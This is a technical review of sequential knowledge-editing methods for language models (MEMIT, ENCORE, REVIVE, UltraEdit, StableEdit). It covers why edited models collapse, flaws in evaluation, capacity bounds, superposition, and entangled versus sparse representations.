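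One result in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) fits the account less well. The paper also reports steady growth in the norms of GPT2-XL's edited matrices, but the norm of internal activations fell after ROME edits, so larger weights apparently don't always produce larger activations.

Gupta and colleagues attacked the growth in two places. Locate-then-edit methods search for a new value v* by gradient descent, and the search usually runs too long. Unedited Llama-3-8B gave facts it knew a probability of 0.49 on average, while ROME's batch version pushed edited facts to 0.99. The first change was to stop the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. The other was to add a penalty on the size of the edit, which alters MEMIT's formula by one term:

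Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λₚK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The term λₙI matters most in directions that protected keys rarely use. Without it, changes in those directions incur almost no penalty, and MEMIT makes very large ones.

The combined method, ENCORE, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 89 percent of the edits, compared with 50 percent under plain MEMIT. This test, from the CounterFact dataset, compares only those two probabilities, so a model that produces noise would also score about 50. Plain MEMIT also scored 49 on paraphrases and 51 on nearby facts, which suggests that the model had lost most of its abilities. With ENCORE, the average over six general tasks stayed near that of the unedited model. The penalty accounts for most of the gain in edit scores, but with the penalty alone, the model wrote very repetitive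 text. Early stopping largely fixed that.

### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues located the fault in the structure of the weights themselves. Any matrix can be written as a sum

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

in which each component responds to one input direction vᵢ and writes to one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. The σ's are the *singular values*, and the components with the largest ones are the dominant directions.

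To find out which components matter, they rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama 3 from only the strongest ones, which together accounted for 5 percent of the sum of the singular values. The model recovered about 63 percent of its original performance on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They then added random noise of equal total size to different parts of the spectrum. Noise in the strongest fifth severely damaged the model, while noise in the weakest 30 percent did almost no damage. During the 2,000 MEMIT edits described above, the dominant directions slowly rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions.

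The remedy, REVIVE, is a filter that works on top of any editor. It expands each proposed change in the same directions,

ΔW = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

and deletes every term in which either the input or the output direction is among the dominant ones. The filter needs no sample of protected text because it reads what to protect from the original weights.

After 10,000 ZsRE edits with plain MEMIT, Llama 3 gave 0.08 percent of the new answers. Adding REVIVE's filter raised this to 83 percent. Across the editors that Zhang and colleagues combined with REVIVE, models kept an average of 86 percent of their GLUE performance, while plain MEMIT had brought it close to zero after only 3,000 edits. REVIVE still helped at 20,000 edits, but it protected nearby facts less well. On CounterFact, the unedited model preferred the true answer for 90 percent of these facts, compared with 62 percent for the model edited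 with MEMIT and REVIVE.

The rotation of the dominant directions and the growth of the norm are probably the same change measured in two ways. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to about 20,900. When the accumulated edits are 200 times larger than the original matrix, they are bound to determine the strongest directions of the edited matrix. With REVIVE, the norm reached only 163, even though the method has no penalty on size.

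### Correcting for what all the edits have in common

How fast the disturbances from many edits add up depends on whether they share a direction. UltraEdit, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), removes the shared part. For each new fact it runs the model once forward and once backward, and records two vectors at the layer to be edited. One is the key h. The other is the gradient v, which indicates how the layer's output should change to make the right answer more likely. The method keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s of both vectors over all edits so far, and normalizes each new one:

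h̃ = (h − mₕ)/sₕ, ṽ = (v − mᵥ)/sᵥ

It then sets the requested change to −η‖h̃‖²ṽ, where η is a fixed step size, and computes the edit with

Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + I)⁻¹

where H holds the raw keys of the batch and V the requested changes. There is no iterative search for v*, which makes an edit to Llama 3 take about 0.07 seconds instead of AlphaEdit's 6. The result is close to a single, carefully scaled gradient step, so UltraEdit sits near the border between editing and training.

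Gu and colleagues attribute its stability to normalization, which they say turns the covariance C into roughly the identity matrix, so that MEMIT's formula reduces to theirs. But that argument requires normalized keys in the last formula, and the algorithm uses raw keys there. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, offer a better explanation. They split each gradient into a part that all edits share and a part specific to the fact. Subtracting the running mean removes the shared part, and it does so more accurately as more edits supply data. With the shared part gone, the weight changes for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular on average. Their sum therefore grows far more slowly than if they all pointed the same way.

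This would also explain a surprising result on Llama 3, where the second half of a long series of edits succeeded more often when the model had already received the first half. Ma and colleagues based an editor called StableEdit on this effect. It begins with a few warm-up edits and also corrects for correlations between the entries of v.

Their proof has gaps. It assumes that every edit is an independent draw from a single distribution, but real updates often arrive in clusters, such as all the results of an election. It also assumes that the average gradient drifts less and less as editing goes on. Nobody can observe the true drift, so they show that a running estimate of the average settles down. But a running average changes less with each step because it covers more data, so the estimate would settle to some extent even if the true average kept drifting.

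In two ablation tests, removing normalization kept the edits from taking effect but did not damage the models, probably because raw gradients are too small for the step size. Gu and colleagues report a drastic drop on ZsRE, where the share of new answers falls from 84 percent to 36.15 percent, but the three unedited models in that test also average 36.15 percent. StableEdit without normalization also scores almost exactly the same as the unedited model. A more informative test kept the normalization but froze the running statistics. The share of new answers fell to 1.1 percent and accuracy on unrelated questions to 0.07 percent, so out-of-date statistics do ruin a model.

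### Same starting weights, different outcome

These results are easiest to compare on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with edits from ZsRE. The figures for the first three editors come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for the last two from Ma and colleagues. The GLUE results may come from separate runs.

| Editor | Edits | New answers given | GLUE performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 0.1% | near zero after 3,000 edits |
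| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 90.6% | collapsed after 8,000 edits |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 83.5% | about 86% kept, averaged over editors with REVIVE |
| UltraEdit | 20,000 | 90.1% | largely stable to 30,000 edits |
| StableEdit | 20,000 | 90.6% | close to the unedited model to 30,000 edits |

None of these editors retrained the network beforehand to separate its features, so the model starts with the same superposition whether the editor is MEMIT or StableEdit. Superposition alone therefore can't explain why models broke after a few hundred edits, and most of that early collapse was due to the editing method. REVIVE is the most direct evidence, because it added only a filter and kept the base editor, requests and starting weights the same.

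The improvement is easy to overstate, though. Most of these experiments apply edits in batches of 100, so 10,000 edits change the weights only 100 times. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best with all edits in one batch and got rapidly worse as the batches shrank. *HiEdit* (2026) describes making 8,000 edits one at a time as a harder and more realistic test than the usual batches.

The success rate also still falls as edits accumulate. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset drawn from real changes to Wikidata, the share of edits for which Llama 3 gave the new answer fell from 80 percent after 17,000 edits to 69 percent after 500,000 with UltraEdit, and from 81 to 72 percent with StableEdit. The cause could be interference, too little capacity in the edited layers, or both.

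### Tests that flattered the editors

Many published success rates are measured with *teacher forcing*. The evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether the model would have predicted each token of the answer from the text before it. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer is "Horacio Coppola". Even if the model gets the first name wrong, it is given "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola". A real user types only the question, so the model has to continue from its own output, and one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

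Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 trivia and search questions, and edited models to answer questions they had got wrong. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96 percent for single edits, but six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent when Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers. The new questions were only slightly harder, so most of the gap came from the difference in scoring.

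The old tests inflated scores more by cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer than by using teacher forcing. On Llama 3, with only the bare question as the prompt, turning off teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 98.5 to 96.7 percent. Letting the model stop on its own lowered ROME's score from 95 to 48 percent, and that of a fine-tuning method from 100 to 20. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", for example, or adding something false. This is a real defect, but a different one from failing to store the fact.

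Standard tests can also miss the collapse of a whole model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five combinations of model and method after 1,000 edits. Three had fallen to about chance on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, while edit success stayed at 100 percent and the locality score looked normal. Two of these failures were AlphaEdit on Qwen and MEMIT on Mistral, though MEMIT did not break Qwen. The third was LoRA fine-tuning with aggressive settings, so gradient training can break a model in much the same way. The usual locality test misses this damage because it takes its unrelated facts from the same kind of data as the edits, as *Moir* explains.

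A high locality score can even be a bad sign, because an edit that has no effect also leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that GRACE, which stores edits in an external module, scored 100 percent on locality after 1,000 edits but only about 2 percent on the edits themselves. After 2 million edits with UltraEdit, Llama 3 answered 78 percent of the supposedly unrelated questions correctly, up from 27 percent before editing. The edits may have taught it the format of the questions or covered many of the same facts. Either way, the score no longer measures how well old behaviour survived.

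### The argument that the damage is unavoidable

Ren and colleagues reject the optimistic reading. In their view, changing the editing algorithm makes little difference, because any edit can disturb the directions in which a layer's output hardly varies. To measure this, they collect n outputs, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values σₖ of the resulting matrix. The output then normally varies by σₖ/√n along direction k. If an edit shifts the output by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

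Rₖ = √n·|cₖ| / σₖ

A shift of 0.1 gives an R of 0.01 where the output normally varies by 10, and an R of 100 where it varies by 0.001. If each edit shifts the output in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The argument assumes that outputs vary very unevenly across directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed during editing. Ren and colleagues test all three assumptions. The outputs do vary unevenly, but this is most severe in the last layers, while editing methods typically change layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3. By their measure of effective dimension, layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B uses 79 percent of its 4,096 dimensions and layer 31 uses only 25 percent. Some of the most extreme values may also be artefacts, because the smallest singular value in layer 5 is less than a ten-millionth of the largest, a ratio below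 the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The directions don't stay fixed over a long series of edits, because the weak ones drift quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the damage worse than their formula predicts, but it also means the formula no longer describes what happens.

A more serious gap is that a large R does not necessarily change behaviour, since later layers may not use a weak direction. To link R to harm, Ren and colleagues correlate it with test scores over a series of edits. For ROME the correlations are strong, between −0.86 and −0.91 on all four measures. But R and the scores both depend on the number of edits, so anything that accumulates during editing would correlate with falling scores. For AlphaEdit, the most durable weight editor in their tests, none of the four correlations is statistically significant.

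REVIVE provides a partial test, since it forces every edit into the weaker directions of the weight matrix. If disturbing weak directions were what ruins models, REVIVE should have made the damage worse. However, Zhang and colleagues measured directions of the weights, while Ren and colleagues measured directions of the activations, and the two may differ. The formula also gives an editor some freedom, because R depends on cₖ and the argument allows output changes with almost no component along the weakest directions.

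The experiments are harder to dismiss than the theory. Ren and colleagues let the models write their own answers and had another language model judge them. Under these conditions, ROME and several other methods collapsed. After the full ZsRE series of edits on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit gave 69 percent of the new answers, and 56 percent when the questions were paraphrased. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it gave 46 percent, and that model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 percent to 8 percent. The retrieval baseline gave 90 percent of the new answers and kept accuracy on unrelated questions at 15.5 percent, but it responded more slowly.

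Retrieval never has to fit new facts into existing weights, though, so its success doesn't show how well the best possible editor could do. The paper also reports that the reasoning model was about as good at mathematics after 100 AlphaEdit edits as before, which is evidence against damage being unavoidable. It states that its findings should not count as a "wholesale rejection" of weight editing, which might still work with better regularization.

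Their main comparison does not include ENCORE, REVIVE or UltraEdit, the methods that provide that regularization. Gu and colleagues tested general abilities after 20,000 edits but not after 2 million. Running the newer editors one edit at a time under the stricter scoring, and testing reasoning along the way, could narrow the dispute.

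## How much can a fixed number of weights hold, however well they are edited?

Even the most durable editing methods performed worse as edits to Llama 3 accumulated to half a million, possibly because the edited layers were running out of room. Every network can hold only a limited amount of information because its weights have a finite number of possible settings. This limit applies to retraining as much as to editing, but a calculation from the model's size suggests that half a million edits were far below it.

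### The counting bound

Suppose a network has N parameters and the computer uses b bits for each. The weights then have 2^(Nb) possible settings, so there are at most 2^(Nb) different networks. Now suppose someone wants to be able to store any set of F facts, where each fact has V possible answers. There are V^F such sets, and each needs its own network. V^F therefore can't exceed 2^(Nb), which means that

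F ≤ Nb / log₂V

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a general limit that holds however the weights were chosen. If one architecture must be able to compute every function in a family, almost every function in that family needs at least as many bits of weights as the base-2 logarithm of the family's size. This is true of any architecture, even a procedure that no computer could run.

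The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below one half, for any set of functions that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, because no single network can match two such functions to within ε.

The bound on F assumes that the facts are unrelated. A multiplication table of any size follows from one short rule, so a network that computes the rule can answer far more questions than it could if the answers were arbitrary. The number of different networks is also somewhat below 2^(Nb), because some weight settings are equivalent. For example, reordering the hidden units of an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. In a block with 10,000 hidden units and 8,192 weights per unit, this reduces capacity by only about 0.0014 bits per weight.

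An editor can get close to the bound by calculating the weights directly. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts. The matrices in the first half of the MLP are random. The last matrix is the sum of one term per fact, which is the fact's value vector times the hidden activations that its key produces. When keys and values point in random directions, storing F facts this way takes on the order of F log F parameters. The counting bound is of the same order if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, so a better formula could reduce the number of parameters only by a constant factor.

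### How much trained models store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage with invented biographies. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer were drawn at random, so the exact information content was known. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This figure was about the same across model sizes and shapes, even for transformers without MLP layers. With 100 exposures per fact, it fell to about 1 bit. Both figures cover only the facts, not the wording of the sentences that contained them.

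In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize. They measured how many fewer bits it takes to encode the data with the trained model than without it, and enlarged the dataset until this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measure counts anything that makes a token easier to predict, including partly learned strings, which may be why the figure is higher than 2.

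*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels in another transformer family and found a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Storage again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That proportionality seems reliable, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of data.

These figures measure how much models stored through gradient training, so they are lower bounds on what the weights can hold, not limits on what an editor could store. The hard limit is the number of bits used for each parameter, usually 16. Trained models make little use of extra precision. Morris and colleagues found that models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li could round trained weights to 8 bits without losing any knowledge, but rounding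 to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In theory, an editor could store more in each weight. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) cite constructions that store N arbitrary labels in about √N parameters. But each parameter then needs about √N bits, so the total number of bits is no smaller. They call these constructions unwieldy and note that training can't find them at realistic precision.

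### A budget for 8 billion parameters

To convert bits into facts, we need to know how many bits each fact takes. In the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes 16 bits, while a birth city is one of 200 and takes 7.6. A real fact might have a million possible answers, which takes 20 bits if they are equally likely. Predictable answers take fewer bits, and storing an unfamiliar name takes more. At 20 bits per fact, a model with 8 billion parameters has the following capacity.

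| Assumed rate | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.785 | 6.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 16 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 29 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Ceiling of the 16-bit format | 16 | 128 billion | 6.4 billion |

These totals are rough. Morris and colleagues average capacity estimates from models with at most 6.9 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size assumed here. Estimates of how much there is to know vary even more. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates cover different collections and different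 amounts of training, but the wide gap between them shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

The capacity estimate is still precise enough to rule out a lack of total capacity as the cause of early collapse. A thousand edits at 20 bits each need 20,000 bits, which 10,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The models that ROME and MEMIT ruined with 1,000 edits had at least 7 billion parameters. Half a million edits would need 10 million bits. A single value matrix in Llama 3, the kind that MEMIT edits, has 4,096 × 14,336 entries and could hold about 117 million bits at the same rate. That matrix already stores other information, and it is an open question how much of it an editor would have to sacrifice.

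### Why features share directions

Superposition is possible because a layer of width d has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an absolute cosine similarity above ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²d/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that about e^(ε²d/4) random vectors can have every pairwise absolute similarity below ε. For d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions, or seven per dimension, at ε = 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at ε = 0.2.

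In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this room when their features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

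*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller case to show why sparsity matters. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and recovers the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Both values are correct unless both features are present, when they cancel and both values are 0. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing only one feature and dropping the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If p is 0.01, sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50.

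The cancellation destroys information. Three equally active features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane also sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one where no features are active. Sparsity makes such collisions rare but doesn't eliminate them.

The number of dimensions a set of features needs therefore depends mostly on how many are active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers m features, at most k of which are active at once. If each feature has to be recovered by a weighted sum of the activations, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and the minimum is nearly as high. An elaborate nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). For a million features with ten active, these come to roughly 1,400 and 115 dimensions, leaving out constant factors. The larger number is probably more relevant to a network,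 because the next layer begins with weighted sums. The paper also shows that adding a bias and a simple nonlinearity to each readout hardly raises the number of features that can be recovered from a given number of dimensions.

### Storing features and computing with them

The exponential figure describes how many features a vector of activations can represent. It doesn't mean a layer can compute exponentially many new features, because the instructions for computing them have to fit into its weights.

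Adler and Shavit study a layer that takes yes-or-no features and outputs m′ new ones, each true when two particular inputs are both true. The counting bound applies to the list of input pairs. A million such outputs can appear in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, this requires about 9 million parameters, or a square matrix about 3,000 neurons wide. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind.

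They also give a construction that comes close to the bound. In its simplest form, each output has its own random set of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs, when true, adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so the neurons are active only if both inputs are true. Different sets overlap a little, which causes small errors that later steps remove by averaging and rounding. The network needs about √m′ log m′ neurons when no more than two inputs are true at once. That number rises exponentially with the number of true inputs.

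The bound concerns the ability to compute any requested list of pairs, and a particular list can need far fewer parameters. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that computes every possible pair of d inputs with a width of roughly √d, which is less than the bound would allow for that many arbitrary outputs. "All pairs" is a single fixed function, so no extra bits are needed to specify which pairs are wanted. Similarly, the number of parameters needed to install a new operation depends on how much arbitrary detail it contains, and a regular procedure may need very few.

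### The budget for exact edits

An exact edit delivers the requested vector and changes no protected output. It uses more of a layer's capacity than storing a fact does, so a layer can hold far fewer exact edits than facts.

Let d be the number of entries in a key and r the rank of the protected keys, meaning the number of independent directions they span. To leave every protected output unchanged, an edit Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. Such a Δ responds only to the part of a key that lies outside the span of the protected keys, and that part has d − r dimensions. If q edits are to be able to request any output changes whatsoever, their keys must be independent after the editor removes everything inside that span. This is possible only if

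q ≤ d − r

If the protected keys in a layer of GPT-J spanned r = 10,000 of the d = 16,384 directions, an editor could make at most 6,384 independent exact edits there, because each edit joins the protected set and uses up a direction. An editor can find r without storing all the protected keys, because, as *EvoEdit* (2025) explains, K₀ and the much smaller d × d matrix K₀K₀ᵀ have the same unused directions. In practice, r usually equals d, so no such edits are possible.

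AlphaEdit makes room for new edits only by protecting existing outputs approximately rather than exactly. Liu and colleagues, who developed BetaEdit, found that AlphaEdit often disturbed protected outputs more than MEMIT did on Llama 3. *MetaKE* (2026) suggests monitoring the remaining room and switching to other layers or smaller batches when little is left.

Exact edits waste a lot of capacity. An exact edit to GPT-J sets all 4,096 entries of the output vector for one input direction, which uses up one adjustable weight per entry. At 2 bits per weight, that's about 8,000 bits for a 20-bit fact. A language model doesn't need this precision, because it only has to give the right answer a higher score than any other.

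Nichani and colleagues show how much this relaxation gains. Take a d × d matrix built as

W = Σⱼ uⱼkⱼᵀ

where the keys kⱼ and the answer vectors uⱼ are random unit vectors. For key kᵢ, the matrix returns uᵢ plus a small amount of every other answer vector. The score of an answer is its dot product with this output. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other stored facts adds noise of about 1/d to every score, with random sign, so N facts add noise of about √N/d. With d = 4,096 and N = 100,000, the noise is about 0.08, and the best-scoring wrong answer typically reaches only about a third. The matrix stores 24 times as many facts as it has input dimensions. In general, its capacity grows like d², up to logarithmic factors, whereas exact storage of independent outputs stops at d. The proof requires each answer to belong to only one key; if many keys share answers, the capacity can be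 as low as d.

A matrix with d input dimensions can store more than d facts only if their keys overlap, because at most d keys can be perpendicular. This superposition also makes edits interfere. Gradient training can benefit from it too. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), a trained one-layer transformer reached the best possible scaling in some settings.

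Editing more layers also raises the exact budget, since each layer adds its own d − r, but the gain is modest compared with what approximation offers. Llama 3 still gave most of the new answers after half a million edits, which is more than the 458,752 entries in the keys of all its 32 layers combined.

Approximate storage has to leave a safety margin. Garcia and colleagues placed fact-storing MLPs inside a transformer and found that recall stayed poor when the right answers only barely outscored the wrong ones. The attention layers delivered slightly inaccurate keys, and the errors were enough to tip the result. For random keys and values, they prove that the smallest lead over any wrong answer is at least

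1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of hidden units, d is here the width of the vectors entering the MLP, and c is a constant. Adding 1 percent more facts increases the subtracted term by only about half a percent. A layer with a comfortable lead can therefore take many more facts with little harm, while one near its limit starts to lose those with the smallest leads.

A further experiment tested how much of the damage from editing comes from lack of room. The researchers replaced the old MLP with a new one that stored the revised facts. When a tenth of the facts changed, the replacement gave nearly perfect results, while the scores of earlier editing methods fell to as low as about 30 percent. The failures in this proof of concept therefore came from the editing methods rather than a lack of room. But building such a replacement requires a complete list of what the layer should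 store, which nobody has for a real language model.

### How full are trained models?

Retraining faces the same counting bound as editing, so the limit is fundamental and set by the model's size. It matters in practice only if a model has little slack, meaning capacity that an editor can use without losing anything worth keeping. The evidence on how much slack models have is indirect and mixed.

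Large models probably have few unused weights, because they are trained on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. In their experiments with real text, models memorized individual samples until they reached capacity. With still more data, the models memorized less and relied more on general patterns.

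But a model that is full may hold a lot of useless information. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each useful training token with seven tokens of junk. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, it fell only by a factor of 2. Both models had the same architecture, so the first could have held about ten times as many useful facts. If web-trained models resemble the first model, an editing method that could separate junk from useful facts would have plenty of space to reuse.

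Experiments on trained models also suggest some spare capacity, since Llama 3 tolerated noise in its weakest directions and StableEdit's 30,000 edits. Both results rely on language-understanding tests, though, which could easily miss the loss of thousands of obscure facts. A better test would be to train models on known sets of random facts, filling some to half their capacity and others almost completely, and then edit in new facts while checking all the old ones. If capacity is what limits editors, the fuller models should fail after far fewer edits.

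Replacing a fact should in principle take less space than adding one, because the new answer can use the space that held the old one. ROME and MEMIT may not save this space. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that they leave the old fact in place and only divert attention from it. If so, every correction uses additional capacity.

The limit rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whether the extra parameters come from a larger model or from modules added to a frozen one. The extra parameters needn't make the model much slower. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that split their MLP layers into 32 "experts" and used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token. These models stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

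Greater width should also reduce interference. In a toy model, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that errors come from omitted features when superposition is weak. When it is strong, the model represents nearly all features and errors come from their overlap, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, the fitted loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that the analysis treats tokens as features and examines only the models' output layer, so the match doesn't prove that overlap drives the loss throughout the network.

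## Must features be tangled together, or does training make them so?

A wider network has more room to keep its features separate, but gradient training doesn't specifically reward it for doing so. Training rewards correct outputs, and many different weight settings produce the same outputs. Some of those settings may be much easier to edit than the one training finds.

### Tangled without being crowded

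Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents only two features, A and B, in the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). This isn't superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features. A neuron in the next layer detects A with the weights (0.6, 0.8), so it returns 1 for A and 0 for B. If an editor sets the first weight to zero, intending to change only the response to A, both responses change, to 0.64 for A and −0.48 for B.

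An editor who knows the two directions can avoid this. Halving both weights lowers the response to A to 0.5 and leaves the response to B at 0. So this entanglement is a problem only for editors who change one weight at a time or don't know which directions the network uses. It is a limit of the method, although finding the right directions among thousands of dimensions is hard.

The way a network organizes its calculations can cause worse trouble. It may compute the same thing in several places and mix each copy with unrelated calculations. An editor then has to find every copy, and choosing different directions will not merge them. This can happen even in a network with plenty of capacity.

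### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that ordinary gradient training tends to produce such duplicated, mixed-up calculations. They call the result a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if those mechanisms interfere with things that should be independent. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

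Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that draw pictures. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one image. Each hidden neuron's responses also form an image, which lets researchers see everything the neuron does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the most interesting ones, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of the networks that produced them to make the next batch. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent produced symmetric shapes, then something like a face, and then a skull.

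Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical. The bred network is symmetric from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular and become symmetric only at the output.

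The difference matters when someone changes a weight. In the bred network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink without disrupting the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two networks can produce all the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internals, as a weight edit does.

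Both skull networks have the same number of weights and do the same job, so neither size nor task made the tangle necessary. The tangle is a limit of the particular network. Using evolution isn't enough to avoid it, though. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the route to an image matters more than the algorithm. Symmetry appeared first in the Picbreeder lineage, and the skull developed from it.

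The trained network might be just as tidy as the bred one, but along other directions, like the neuron that detects A. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the directions in which the activations vary most, and by moving all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the bred network's still varied sensibly. This makes it less likely that the trained network is equally tidy, though the directions of greatest variation need not be its features.

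The choice of images is a bigger problem. People found these pictures by breeding tidy networks, so each picture was certain to have one. An arbitrary image may have no tidy network of that size. A skull also has a strong regularity that a network can represent once and reuse, whereas much of what a language model stores is a huge number of facts with little in common.

The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the total wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. If it had separate circuits for the two sums, an edit to one would not have corrected the other. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have merged the circuits or may have learned to cover more cases, and its correct answers fit either explanation. They also cite studies finding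 that a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello tracks the board with many narrow rules about particular squares. This is better evidence of fracture because it comes from inside the model, but it doesn't show how much of a large language model works this way.

### Training with most weights at zero

If training causes some of the tangle, different training should reduce it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while limiting each neuron to very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

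To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with few or no zero weights) that was equally good at predicting code.

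The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Any change to these parts spreads along all their connections, so an editor would also want to know what else the parts do. They have 41 connections in total, most of which serve some other purpose. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

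The bracket circuit averages its count over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the circuit is real, but the pruning method can mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning algorithm to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy. In another test, many pruned circuits failed completely on prompts that the whole model got right 81 percent of the time. Drori attributes these problems to the pruning, not the sparse training, but the factor of 16 depends on that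 pruning.

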